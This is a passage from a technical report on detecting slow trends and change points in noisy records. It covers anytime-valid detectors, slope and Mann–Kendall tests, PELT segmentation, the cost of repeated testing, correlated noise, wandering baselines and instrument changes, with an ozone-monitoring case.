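This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with the likelihood ratio replaced by a simpler factor. In control, the factor averages at most 1, so M grows by at most 1 per observation on average. With an alarm at M = A, the average number of observations before a false alarm (ARL0) is therefore at least A, whatever the distribution of the data. For small shifts, the best choice of b gives nearly as much evidence per observation as the likelihood ratio for normal data.

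A *confidence sequence* is a series of ranges, one after each observation, that all contain the true mean with a set probability, such as 95 percent. With a 95 percent sequence, an analyst who signals when a range excludes the baseline has at most a 5 percent risk of ever giving a false alarm. Statisticians call such methods *anytime-valid* because the guarantee holds whenever the analyst stops. But each range pools all the data so far, so a drift that begins after a long quiet period takes a long time to detect. Starting a new sequence at every observation solves this, but it limits only how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one.

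An e-detector can also target a drift. The user runs a separate product of factors for each candidate start, lets b grow with the time since that start, and adds up the products. If the assumed slope is wrong, the false-alarm guarantee still holds and detection is only slower. As before, the simple update is lost, because the detector has to keep a product for every start. The guarantee also depends on m0, so if the normal level of the series rises above m0 for harmless reasons, the detector will eventually signal.

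## What do trend tests and change-point analysis add by looking back over the record?

An analyst can use trend tests and change-point analysis even when no stretch of the record is known to be in control, because these methods estimate the level and the change from the same data. A control chart compares new observations with a known baseline, which many series lack. The record may be short, or the drift may have begun before monitoring started.

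### The slope of a fitted line

The most common trend test fits a straight line by least squares and checks whether its slope is further from zero than chance would explain. With n evenly spaced observations, t̄ as the average of the observation numbers and noise of standard deviation σ, the estimated slope and its variance are

```
slope = Σ (t − t̄) x_t / Σ (t − t̄)²

variance = σ² / Σ (t − t̄)² ≈ 12σ² / n³
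```

The approximation holds because the squared distances from the midpoint add up to n(n² − 1)/12. Doubling the record therefore divides the variance by about eight, because each new observation adds information and, being further from the middle of the record, has more leverage on the slope.

To detect a drift of θ with a given power, its size has to exceed the standard error of the slope by a factor of z_α + z_β. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, z_α is 1.96, and for 80 percent power, z_β is 0.84. Solving for n gives

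```
n ≈ ( 12 (z_α + z_β)² / θ² )^(1/3)
```

| Slope θ | Observations needed | Shift of the mean by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 2.1σ |
| 0.01 | 98 | 0.98σ |
| 0.001 | 455 | 0.46σ |
| 0.0001 | 2,112 | 0.21σ |

The slope enters as θ^(−2/3), exactly as in the cube-root law for sequential detection, so looking back changes the constant but not the exponent.

The constant is fairly large because the test must estimate the level as well as the slope. An analyst who knew the baseline and that the drift began with the first observation would have four times as much information about the slope, and would need only 62 observations at θ = 0.01. Some in-control history before the drift helps for the same reason. With 100 in-control observations first, a trend test on the whole record reaches 80 percent power after 78 observations of drift instead of 98. Too much history dilutes the trend, and after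 1,000 in-control observations the test needs about 107 observations of drift.

Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, derived the sample-size rule for surveys of wild animals, using the yearly percentage change in place of the slope and the percentage error of one survey in place of σ. A single aerial count of California sea otters had an error of about 13 percent. If the population grew by 30 percent over five annual surveys, with one flight each, the test would have only a 40 percent chance of detecting the growth. Reaching 95 percent power at the same yearly rate would take eight surveys. These figures are slightly optimistic because they treat the size of the noise as known, when in practice it must be estimated from only five or eight points.

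Gerrodette also calculated the effect of surveying less often. If the population grows 5 percent a year and each survey has two flights, surveying every third year halves the number of surveys needed. But detection then takes nine years instead of seven, by which time the population has grown by 55 percent instead of 41.

### Counting rising pairs

The Mann–Kendall test uses only the order of the values. It takes every pair of observations, counts how many rise and how many fall from the earlier to the later, and subtracts. The result is S. The table works through eight invented values:

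| Observation | Value | Later values that are higher | Later values that are lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | – | – |
| Total | | 22 | 6 |

S, the number of rising pairs minus the number of falling pairs, is 22 − 6 = 16. Without a trend, all 40,320 possible orders of eight values are equally likely, and 1,230 of them have six or fewer falling pairs. That is 3.05 percent, or 6.1 percent when equally strong falling trends are included, so the result narrowly misses significance at the 5 percent level. For longer records without a trend, S has a nearly normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18, where n is the number of values.

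*Sen's slope* estimates the size of the trend as the median of the slopes between all pairs of observations. Here there are 28 pairs, and the median is 0.21 per observation. Least squares gives 0.22, with a p-value of 2.4 percent. The regression test has the lower p-value of the two tests because it uses the distances between values and assumes normal noise.

That assumption can lead to large errors when it fails. Suppose someone types the last value as 16 instead of 1.6. S stays at 16, and Sen's slope rises only to 0.28. The least-squares slope rises to 1.42, but its p-value also rises, to about 10 percent, because the wrong value inflates the estimate of the noise. The Mann–Kendall test resists such errors, yet on long records with normal noise it needs only about 1.5 percent more observations than regression for the same power.

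### Finding the date of a step

To date a single step by change-point analysis, the analyst splits the record at every possible date and compares the means on either side. With a split after observation τ, the log-likelihood ratio in favour of a step is

```
G(τ) = τ (n − τ) / (2nσ²) × (mean after − mean before)²
```

The best date for the change is the one with the largest G. Searching for that date raises the threshold for significance. At the 5 percent level, 2G has to exceed 3.84 if the analyst fixed the date in advance, but nearly 9 if the analyst took the largest value over the middle 70 percent of a long record.

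*Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) describes the usual way to find several changes in one record. Each segment gets a score for how badly its own mean fits the data, typically twice the negative log-likelihood. The analyst adds a penalty β for every change and picks the segmentation with the lowest total. Without the penalty, the best fit would put a change between every two observations. A common choice of β comes from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds log(n) for each extra parameter, where n is the number of observations. A step adds two parameters, its date and a new mean, so β is 2 log(n).

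A record of n observations has 2^(n−1) possible segmentations, far too many to try one by one. *Binary segmentation* finds the best single split, then splits each half again for as long as the total falls. It is fast, but an early mistake is permanent. An exact alternative builds up the answer from shorter records. If F(t) is the lowest total for the first t observations, then

```
F(s) = smallest value, over all t < s, of  F(t) + cost of segment t+1 to s + β
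```

PELT (pruned exact linear time), the algorithm of Killick and colleagues, speeds up this search by permanently dropping any date that can no longer be the last change in a longer record. It still finds the exact minimum. When changes keep occurring as the record grows, its running time increases only in proportion to the record's length.

### How a trend becomes a staircase

Even an exact minimum can mislead if the model is wrong. In the eight values above, the squared deviations from the overall mean add up to 3.28. Fitting a straight line reduces that sum by 1.97, and fitting a single step at the sixth value reduces it by 1.93. The two models fit almost equally well, but an analyst whose software fits only steps will report a sudden change at observation 6.

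On longer records, the same software fits several steps. Take 100 observations that rise steadily by 0.03σ each, three σ in all, and leave out the noise, which would add about the same amount to every row:

| Model | Misfit | BIC penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 74.99 | 0 | 74.99 |
| One step | 18.74 | 9.21 | 27.95 |
| Two steps | 8.33 | 18.42 | **26.75** |
| Three steps | 4.68 | 27.63 | 32.31 |
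| Straight line | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

The best-fitting step model has two steps, at observations 34 and 67, although no abrupt change occurred at either. If the trend continues and the analyst repeats the exercise at observation 200, the best fit has four steps, at observations 41, 81, 121 and 161, and neither of the earlier dates remains. Real change points should stay roughly where they are as data accumulate, so evenly spaced dates that move with each update are a sign of a trend.

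For gentler trends, the step model has the opposite problem and misses the change. At 0.01σ per observation, it detects no change after 100 observations, although the slope test has about 82 percent power by then. An appendix to *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection* (2014) shows both failures in simulations of a refined form of binary segmentation, which almost completely missed gentle trends and placed false change points in steeper ones, often near the middle.

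Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, analysed one of the world's longest temperature records, the annual series for central England from 1659 to 2020. A model that allowed only steps gave seven changes, with the last three levels rising through the modern warming. It had a slightly better BIC score than a model with trends. To see how often BIC would favour steps over a real trend, they simulated 500 series with the same weak trend and noise as the record since 1772. Selecting by BIC gave the correct trend model in only 18 percent of them. Shi and colleagues recommend including trends in the model whenever there is any suspicion of one. Simulations in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) support this advice, since three methods that modelled the trend and the seasons rarely reported a change when there was none.

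*Segmented regression* replaces the steps with straight lines that meet at a bend. For each candidate date, the analyst fits one slope before it and another after it, then keeps the date with the best fit. This suits a process that is stable and then starts to drift. For central England, the best fit with joined lines had its only bend at 1973. When Shi and colleagues allowed the line to jump as well as bend, the latest change moved to 1988, and that model fitted better. On the data since 1772, the joined lines showed no bend. The date therefore depended on whether the lines had to meet, and the historical question gives little guidance on that choice.

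The number of slope changes is also uncertain. *Detecting linear trend changes in data sequences* (2019) compared several methods on the same simulated signals. On one signal, the two best methods found the correct number in 89 and 86 of 100 runs. Another was correct in 28, and trend filtering found at least three too many in every run.

### When did a gradual change begin?

Even the correct model gives a rough date. Suppose the analyst knows the baseline precisely and knows that the drift is a straight line. After m observations of drift, the standard error of the estimated start is about

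```
2 / (θ √m)   observations
```

When a trend first becomes detectable, the standard error of its estimated starting date is about a fifth of the time since it began, and a 95 percent range covers about four fifths of that time. These ratios are the same for every slope. At a slope of θ = 0.01, the slope test reaches 80 percent power 98 observations into the drift, when the standard error is about 20 observations. The estimated date of a one-sigma step is typically off by only a few observations.

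Usually no one knows the shape of the change either. Vogt and Dette (2015), in *Detecting Gradual Changes in Locally Stationary Processes*, developed an estimator that doesn't assume one. For each date u in the record, it tests whether the series was constant up to u by comparing the running total at every earlier date with the total expected under a constant mean. The largest discrepancy reflects only noise before the change and grows afterwards. The estimated start is, in effect, the date at which the discrepancy passes a threshold, which the user sets by choosing an acceptable chance of dating the change too early, such as 10 percent. The method also works for changes in variance or correlation, and for sudden breaks.

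The estimate tends to be late because the discrepancy has to build up before it crosses the threshold. For example, if a drift of θ = 0.01 begins after 100 observations without drift, the estimated start under the 10 percent setting is at least 60 observations after the true one, ignoring noise.

Vogt and Dette prove that the error in estimating when a change began shrinks more slowly, as data accumulate, the smoother the onset is. If the threshold stays nearly constant, halving the error takes four times as many observations over the same period for a jump, 16 times as many for a linear drift and 64 times as many for a drift that starts with zero slope and accelerates. Gradual changes need more data because they give only weak evidence at the start. Better methods can improve on these figures but can't remove that limitation.

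Their simulations show the same pattern. With 500 or 1,000 observations, the estimates clustered tightly around the date of a step, but they were later and more scattered when the mean rose gradually over a tenth of the record. A rival method that assumes an endless straight line was more accurate when the mean followed one, but failed completely when the mean levelled off.

Vogt and Dette also applied the estimator to stock markets in the Asian financial crisis of 1997, to estimate when volatility began to rise. The estimates were 2 September 1996 for Thailand, 5 August 1997 for Indonesia and 2 September 1997 for Hong Kong. The order fits the usual account, in which the crisis began in Thailand. The exact days are much less informative, and each is best read as the date by which the rise had become visible.

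Many decisions don't require knowing when a change began. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) leaves the starting date out and tests whether the mean has moved further from its earlier level than some amount that matters in practice. That question is much easier to answer from the data, provided the user can specify that amount.

### The price of testing again every year

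All the error rates above are for a single test, and rerunning it with each year's data raises the risk of a false positive. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe worked out the cumulative risk in 1969 for normal data and a 5 percent test of the mean after every new observation. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces their figures, along with the stricter thresholds that bring the overall risk back to 5 percent:

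| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Threshold per test for 5 percent overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 32.0% | – |
| 100 | 37.4% | – |

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a school trial with a test after every ten pupils per group. The results were nearly the same, at 19.5 percent after ten tests and 37.6 percent after 100.

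The risk of a false positive grows more slowly than it would for independent tests, because successive tests share most of their data. This overlap limits the risk less for a slope than for a mean, because the latest observations have so much leverage on a slope. When the record doubles, the correlation between the old and new test statistics is 0.71 for a mean but only 0.35 for a slope. Testing at both n and 2n observations gives at least one false positive 9.4 percent of the time for a slope, compared with 8.3 percent for a mean. The 1969 figures therefore understate the risk for trend tests with the same schedule.

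Economists face the same risk when they repeat structural-break tests designed for a record of fixed length. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) proposed procedures that control the overall false-positive rate when monitoring has no planned end.

Clinical trials have the same problem, though they have a planned end, and statisticians have developed several corrections for it. Stuart Pocock's method uses the same stricter threshold at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming method is very strict early on and close to 5 percent at the final look, so it hardly reduces the power of the full trial. Gordon Lan and David DeMets's method spreads the 5 percent risk of a false positive over the trial, which lets researchers change the number of looks along the way. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) describe how slowly such corrections spread in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's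 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson published a simple table of thresholds for doctors in 1974, but US and European regulators didn't endorse such methods until 1998. Monitoring without an end date needs a different tool, such as the procedures of Chu and colleagues, an anytime-valid method or a chart with a chosen ARL0.

For slow trends, the correction lengthens the wait only modestly. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent by the number of planned tests, which keeps the overall chance of a false trend at or below 5 percent however much the tests overlap. With 20 tests, each has a threshold of 0.25 percent, and the number of observations needed at θ = 0.01 rises from 98 to about 122. An analyst who skips the correction waits about a fifth less but has at least a one in four chance of finding a false trend.

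### When to use a periodic test and when to use a chart

When the baseline is known, the running chart detects drift faster than a slope test. At θ = 0.01, the CUSUM with k = 0.25 and an ARL0 of about 1,730 signals after 57 observations on average, with a 3 percent chance of a false alarm by then. A single one-sided slope test at the 5 percent level needs 69 observations to have an even chance of detecting the drift, and the analyst would have to run it at exactly that point. Testing every ten observations adds about five observations to the average delay, and correcting for repeated testing adds more.

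A chart is also the better choice when the drift may start late in a long record or may reverse. A series that climbs for 50 observations and falls back over the next 50 has a fitted slope of about zero. A slope test at the end would miss both the rise and the fall, while a chart could have signaled near the peak.

A periodic slope test is better than a sequential chart when there is no trustworthy baseline. If a series has been drifting since its first observation, a baseline computed from the early data includes part of the drift, so the chart compares later values with the wrong level. The slope test doesn't need the series ever to have been stable. It also suits data that arrive rarely and decisions made at fixed times, such as a review every five years, because an alarm between reviews would change nothing. And it gives an estimate of the slope with a margin of error, which a decision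 maker needs to judge how far the process will have moved by the next review.

Retrospective analysis combines well with a control chart. After the chart gives an alarm, the analyst can fit a bent line to the whole record to estimate how fast the process is moving and roughly when the movement began. The p-value of that fit does not independently confirm the change, though, because the fit includes the data that set off the alarm. Independent confirmation has to come from observations after the alarm or from another series.

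## What happens when the noise is correlated or the baseline is uncertain?

Most of the detection delays given so far are for independent noise and a known, fixed baseline. Correlated noise typically makes a slow drift take two or three times as long to detect, and a baseline that wanders on its own can make it take a hundred times as long. Some measurement faults make the drift undetectable however long the record is.

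### Noise that carries over

High readings tend to follow high readings, because whatever raised the first one has not yet gone away. Qiu, Li and Li (2020), in *A New Process Control Chart for Monitoring Short-Range Serially Correlated Data*, write that such correlation almost always exists in data collected over time. The usual model is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

```
x_t = φ x_{t-1} + ε_t
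```

Here ε_t is new, independent noise, and φ is the correlation between successive observations. Observations j steps apart have a correlation of φ^j. When φ is positive, the average of a long record has (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times the variance it would have if the observations were independent. This factor is 3 at φ = 0.5 and 9 at φ = 0.8, so 900 observations at φ = 0.8 estimate the mean no more precisely than 100 independent ones.

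A CUSUM is especially vulnerable because it adds up runs of high values, and correlated noise produces such runs even when the mean hasn't changed. R. A. Johnson and M. Bagshaw studied the problem in 1974. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) computed run lengths numerically for correlated data with additional random error, and found that correlation can affect both charts significantly. For a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, ARL0 is 931 observations when the data are independent. A rough calculation puts it at about 220 for φ = 0.25 and about 90 for φ = 0.5, which makes false alarms about four and ten times as common.

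The effect of correlation on a Shewhart chart depends on how the analyst estimates σ. *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data* (Wieringa, 1998) cites Wolfgang Schmid's proof that limits at three true standard deviations never give a shorter ARL0 for correlated normal data than for independent data. But many analysts estimate σ from the differences between successive observations, and positive correlation makes those differences smaller. *Methods for Monitoring Process Control and Capability in the Presence of Autocorrelation* (Zalewski, 1995) gives the resulting estimate as √(1 − φ) times the true σ. At φ = 0.5, the nominal three-sigma limits lie at 2.1σ, and 3.4 percent of in-control points fall outside them instead of 0.27 percent. At φ = 0.8, the share rises to 18 percent.

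Walter Shewhart's own data show the effect. His 1931 book charts 204 measurements of electrical resistance in 51 groups of four, and eight of the group averages fall outside the limits. Wieringa estimated φ at 0.55 for these data. With that much correlation, the four values in a group vary less among themselves than independent values would, which makes the limits too narrow, while the group averages vary more. Together, these differences would put about six of the 51 averages outside the limits by chance. When Wieringa allowed for the correlation, only two or three individual measurements looked suspicious.

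Shewhart's alarms were still useful. His colleagues looked for causes and removed those they found, and later measurements stayed within much tighter limits. The correlation may itself have come from a fixable fault.

### Wider limits or forecast errors

One remedy is to keep the chart and adjust its limits. For the CUSUM above, the threshold has to roughly double at φ = 0.5 to restore the original ARL0, and detecting a one-sigma step then takes about twice as long. Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart*, set up such a chart without assuming an AR(1) model. They use training data to estimate the sum of the covariances at all lags, which measures how much a long sum of observations varies.

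The other remedy is to forecast each observation from the earlier ones and chart the forecast errors, or *residuals*. For an AR(1) process with known φ, the residual is x_t − φx_{t-1}. These residuals are independent, so an analyst can use the standard limits. The trouble is that the forecasts follow the change. After a step of δ, the first residual rises by the full δ, but from then on the forecast already includes φδ of it, and each later residual rises by only (1 − φ)δ. Residuals also vary less than the original data, with a standard deviation of √(1 − φ²). Measured against that, the lasting shift is

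```
δ √( (1 − φ) / (1 + φ) )
```

At φ = 0.8, a one-sigma step looks like a step of a third of a sigma.

A forecast can adapt to a step change until little or none of the step remains in the residuals. Tang (2011), in *Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes*, calls this *forecast recovery* and reports how much of the step remains for six time-series models, from 1.6 times its original size down to zero. In the model where it reaches zero, the forecast is an EWMA with λ = 0.1, and the residuals have lost almost all of the step after 50 observations, so the change has to be detected in the early residuals.

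A slow drift never produces the large residuals that follow a jump before the forecast adjusts, so residual charts lose their one advantage. With an AR(1) model at φ = 0.8, the drift in the residuals is a third as steep as in the data, when each is measured in its own standard deviations. The mean therefore has to move nine σ before the average residual reaches a three-sigma limit, compared with three σ on a chart of the original values. The EWMA forecast does worse because it lags behind a drift by a constant amount, so the average residual settles at ten times the slope, however far the series moves.

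In Wieringa's comparison of Shewhart-type charts, wider limits therefore outperform residuals when φ is positive, unless φ is extremely close to 1. He also proposes adding back part of the lost shift, estimated with an EWMA. At φ = 0.9 and an ARL0 of about 367, that chart detects a one-sigma step after 67 observations on average, compared with 44 for a plain Shewhart chart on independent data. In *The Parameter Selection and Average Run Length Computation for EWMA Control Charts*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2014) report simulations from 1998 in which an EWMA with adjusted limits was also more sensitive than residual charts under positive correlation.

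Theory seems to contradict this. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, note that when φ is known and only the mean changes, the likelihood ratio depends on the data only through x_t − φx_{t-1}. A CUSUM of the residuals is then the optimal chart. The two results are compatible because only the CUSUM adds up the shrunken residuals. An analyst who charts residuals should use a CUSUM or EWMA tuned to the shrunken shift.

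### What correlation costs a trend test

No choice of chart restores the evidence that correlation removes. For a trend test on a long record, the variance of the fitted slope rises by the same factor of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). Because that variance falls with the cube of the record's length, the required record grows only by the cube root of the factor:

| φ | Extra variance | Longer record to detect a step | Longer record to detect a drift | Observations needed at θ = 0.01 |
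|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 times | 1.4 times | 141 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 9 times | 2.1 times | 204 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 19 times | 2.7 times | 261 |

The cube-root law for sequential detection gives the same factor. At φ = 0.8, a slope a third as steep takes 3^(2/3) ≈ 2.1 times as long to detect.

Ignoring the correlation does far more harm than the loss of power from correcting for it. A trend test at the 5 percent level that assumes independent noise finds a false trend in 26 percent of long trendless records at φ = 0.5, and in 51 percent at φ = 0.8. The Mann–Kendall test does not avoid this problem, because it assumes all orders of the values are equally likely, and correlated noise makes orders with long rises and falls more likely.

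Correcting for φ helps less than it should when the record is short, because the estimate of φ tends to be too low. Fitting a trend line removes some of the slow movement that φ describes. With 30 observations and a true φ of 0.8, the usual estimate averages about 0.63, which gives a variance factor of 4.4 instead of 9. The corrected test still finds false trends at several times its nominal rate of 5 percent.

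### A baseline that wanders

AR(1) noise returns to a fixed mean. Many economic and social series seem to have no fixed mean, with each year starting from where the last one ended. The simplest model of this is a *random walk*, in which the baseline takes an independent random step at every observation. Let q be the variance of one step, in units of σ². With q = 0.01, the typical step is 0.1σ, and after 100 observations the baseline has typically moved one σ up or down.

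Now add a drift of θ. Each change from one observation to the next is

```
x_t − x_{t-1} = θ + w_t
```

where w_t has mean zero and variance q. The changes are independent, so the best estimate of θ is their average. But when they are added up, every observation except the first and the last cancels:

```
estimate of θ = (x_n − x_0) / n,   with variance q/n
```

For a two-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power, θ has to be z_α + z_β = 2.8 standard errors from zero, so

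```
θ = (z_α + z_β) √(q/n)

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² q / θ²
```

With θ = 0.01 and q = 0.01, n is 7.84 × 0.01/0.0001, or 784 observations. The same drift in independent noise takes 98. (The derivation leaves out measurement noise, which adds only a few percent to the variance over so long a record.)

The slope now enters as θ^(−2) instead of θ^(−2/3). A drift one-tenth as steep takes 100 times as long to detect, compared with 4.6 times in independent noise:

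| Slope θ | Independent noise: observations | Shift of the mean by then | Random walk, q = 0.01: observations | Drift by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98 | 0.98σ | 784 | 7.8σ |
| 0.001 | 455 | 0.46σ | 78,400 | 78σ |
| 0.0001 | 2,112 | 0.21σ | 7.8 million | 784σ |

This reverses the reassuring result that a slower drift moves the mean less before the analyst detects it. When the baseline wanders, a slower drift moves the mean more, because the wandering accumulates along with the drift, and the drift has to exceed it. Few real series could move 78σ, and a percentage can't wander without limit, so in practice the last two rows mean that no one would ever detect the drift from the series alone.

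More frequent readings don't help either, because only calendar time adds information about the slope. If an analyst takes ten readings in the time of one, both θ and q per reading fall to a tenth. By the formula, the analyst then needs ten times as many readings, which take just as long to collect.

### Why a short record can't settle which noise it has

The choice between these noise models can matter more than the choice of detector, and the data often provide little evidence for choosing between them. For example, a stationary AR(1) model with φ = 0.95 and a random walk whose steps have the same variance as the AR(1) innovations, 0.0975σ², predict nearly the same next value. The AR(1) model forecasts a move 5 percent of the way back to the mean, while the random walk forecasts no change.

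If the AR(1) model is true, each observation adds on average 0.05²/(2 × 0.0975), or 0.013, units of evidence for it. Fifty observations add 0.64, which raises the odds in its favour by a factor of 1.9. This assumes that the analyst knows the mean and φ, so a real comparison would be less conclusive. Yet detecting a drift of θ = 0.01 takes about 330 observations under the AR(1) model and about 7,600 under the random walk, or 23 times as many.

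A wandering baseline is even easier to miss under ordinary measurement noise. With q = 0.01, it raises the variance of successive differences by half a percent, from 2σ² to 2.01σ². An estimate of that variance from 100 observations is typically off by more than 10 percent, so the increase is too small to detect. The wandering shows up only in slow movements, such as the difference between the averages of the two halves of the record. A record has only one such difference, and a real drift would change it too.

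An analyst can get more information from a longer history, from comparable series or from knowledge of what drives the process. Without any of these, it is better to compute the required record length under both models. I don't expect a purely statistical test on 30 or 50 annual values to distinguish the two models.

### A baseline estimated from data

Even a stable baseline has to be estimated, usually by averaging m reference observations. That average has a standard error of σ/√m. Once the analyst fixes the baseline, its error never averages out, and it affects the chart in the same way as a small permanent step in the data.

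With 16 reference observations, the typical error in the baseline is 0.25σ. For the two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, an error of that size cuts the average time to a false alarm (ARL0) from 465 observations to 139. Charts tuned for slow drifts are even more sensitive to this error. The one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 has an ARL0 of about 740 when the baseline is exact. With 100 reference observations, the typical error is 0.1σ, and Siegmund's formula gives an ARL0 of about 260 if the baseline is too low by that amount and about 2,500 if it is too high, but the analyst doesn't know which is the case.

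An overly high baseline also delays the detection of an upward drift. The mean needs an extra 10 observations to make up 0.1σ at θ = 0.01, and an extra 100 at θ = 0.001. Correlation increases the baseline error, which reaches 0.3σ with 100 reference observations at φ = 0.8. Weiß (2017), in *Monitoring of Autocorrelated Processes*, describes the common shortcut of putting the estimated mean, standard deviation and correlation into the formula for the limits as if they were the true values. This may do little harm when the analyst is looking for large steps, but the ignored error can be as large as a drift that the analyst hopes to catch at 0.2σ.

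A reference period that already contains the drift causes a different kind of error, which more data from the same period will not correct. Suppose the noise is independent and the mean rises by two σ over 100 reference observations. The estimated baseline is then halfway up the rise, so the first σ of drift counts as normal. The rise also makes the estimated σ about 15 percent too large, which widens the limits. It produces an apparent correlation of 0.25 between successive observations, so an analyst who corrects for correlation widens the limits again. If the change was complete before the reference period began, the chart cannot reveal it. If the analyst fits a trend to the reference data and treats it as normal behaviour, a drift that continues at the same rate will never cause a true alarm.

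Updating the baseline continually seems like a sensible response to a changing world, but it absorbs slow changes. If the baseline is the average of the previous m observations, a steady drift keeps the new observation only

```
θ (m + 1) / 2
```

above it on average. With m = 100 and θ = 0.001, that is 0.05σ. After 1,000 observations the mean has moved a full σ from where it started, and the new values are still just 0.05σ above their moving baseline. Leaving a gap between the baseline and the present helps. If the 100 baseline observations end 300 observations ago, the distance is 0.35σ. A fixed baseline doesn't lose any of the drift, but it also causes alarms for old, harmless changes, so an analyst may want to run both.

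People who correct a process can absorb a drift in much the same way. Zalewski uses a household thermostat to explain automatic control and warns that frequent adjustments may mask an important cause of variation. If the windows of a house slowly become draughtier, the thermostat runs the furnace for longer, so the temperature stays near its target while the fuel bill rises. Han and Tsung note that in factories, a constant fault turns into a changing shift once feedback control starts to compensate for it. When someone is holding an indicator on target, it may be better to monitor the effort this takes than the indicator itself.

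### Instruments and definitions that change

If the world drifts at a rate θ and the instrument's error drifts at a rate β, the measured series drifts at θ + β. All pairs of rates with the same sum make the data equally probable, so no test or chart can separate the two drifts, however long the record is. For example, a bathroom scale with a weakening spring can show the same rising readings as an accurate scale used by someone who is gaining weight.

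Separating θ from β requires an *anchor*, something the analyst knows has not changed. For example, the analyst can estimate β by weighing the same metal block each week, then subtract it from the measured slope to estimate θ. If the anchor readings are as noisy and as frequent as the ordinary ones, the variance of the estimated slope doubles, and the number of observations needed grows by about 26 percent, a factor of the cube root of two. At θ = 0.01, the number needed rises from 98 to 123. With only one anchor reading for every ten ordinary observations, it rises to about 218.

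Abrupt changes of instrument are easier to correct for if the old and new instruments run side by side for a while, because the paired readings show the offset between them. Without an overlap, the analyst has to estimate the offset from the series itself, where it is hard to distinguish from any drift across the switch. One unknown offset halfway through a record quadruples the variance of the estimated slope, so detecting the same trend requires a record about 1.6 times as long.

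Repeated changes do much more damage. Suppose an agency revises its method every L observations and never measures the overlap. Only the slopes within the separate segments then carry information about the drift, so the variance of the combined estimate is 12σ²/(nL²), and

```
n ≈ 12 (z_α + z_β)² / (θ² L²)
```

With θ = 0.01 and a revision every 20 observations, n is about 2,350. The slope enters as θ^(−2), as it does with a random walk, so a drift one-tenth as steep takes 100 times as long to detect. Even small, independent noise does not prevent this delay if revisions keep making new observations hard to compare with earlier ones.

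Definitions can drift gradually. Suppose raters score documents for quality every year and their standards slowly loosen. The scores rise, but there is no revision date to look up. An anchor here is a fixed set of old documents that each year's raters score again without knowing their age. This works only as far as the old documents still mean the same thing to new readers. If fashions in writing have changed, the raters may mark the old documents down for being dated, and the correction will drift too.

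## How have other fields detected or missed slow trends?

Atmospheric scientists, ecologists and medical statisticians have all looked for slow or lasting changes in records with correlated noise, new instruments and doubtful baselines. They found that one station could confirm an ozone trend in about 14 years, but that some whale populations could halve without surveys detecting the decline.

### Ozone and the number of years needed

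The ozone layer absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet (UV) light, and by the 1980s chlorine from refrigerants and spray cans was destroying part of it. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for how many years of monthly data a station needs to detect a trend:

```
years ≈ [ (3.3 σ / ω) × √( (1 + φ) / (1 − φ) ) ]^(2/3)
```

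Here σ is the standard deviation of the monthly values around the trend, as a percentage of their mean, φ is the correlation between successive months, and ω is the size of the trend in percent per year. This is the earlier sample-size formula for a fitted slope, corrected for autocorrelation. The earlier formula's factor of 12 cancels because a year has twelve readings. The 3.3 gives a 90 percent chance that the estimated trend will be more than two standard errors from zero.

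At the Tateno station in Japan, φ was 0.32, σ was about 3.3 percent, and the trend to be detected was 0.3 percent a year. The first part of the formula is then 36 and the square root is 1.39. Their product is about 50, which gives 13.6 years.

That answer is uncertain because planners have to estimate φ before most of the data exist. If they estimate it from two years of monthly readings, the 95 percent range for Tateno is 9 to 20 years. With five years of readings, the range narrows to about 11 to 17 years.

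The best place to monitor depends on the expected trend as well as the noise. Weatherhead and colleagues applied the formula to 14 American UV stations. Detecting a trend of 5 percent per decade would take 17 years in Tallahassee and 20 in Detroit. But ozone losses were larger farther north, which implied a larger increase in UV there. Detecting the increases expected from those losses would take 26 years in Detroit and 33 in Tallahassee. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where the expected increase was only 0.6 percent per decade, it would take 97 years.

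At some stations, sudden shifts in the measurements were a bigger problem than noise for estimating trends. In Albuquerque, a straight line fitted to the UV record from 1978 to 1990 fell by 0.85 percent a year, four standard errors from zero. But the record also seemed to contain a sudden drop of about 9 percent in September 1986. When Weatherhead and colleagues allowed for that drop, the estimated trend became a rise of 0.10 percent a year with a standard error of 0.32, which is not evidence of a trend.

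In a ten-year record with φ = 0.5, a shift of unknown size in the middle makes the standard error of the trend 1.8 times as large. The factor falls to 1.2 if an overlap between the old and new instruments determines the size of the shift to within a third of the standard deviation of each month's new noise.

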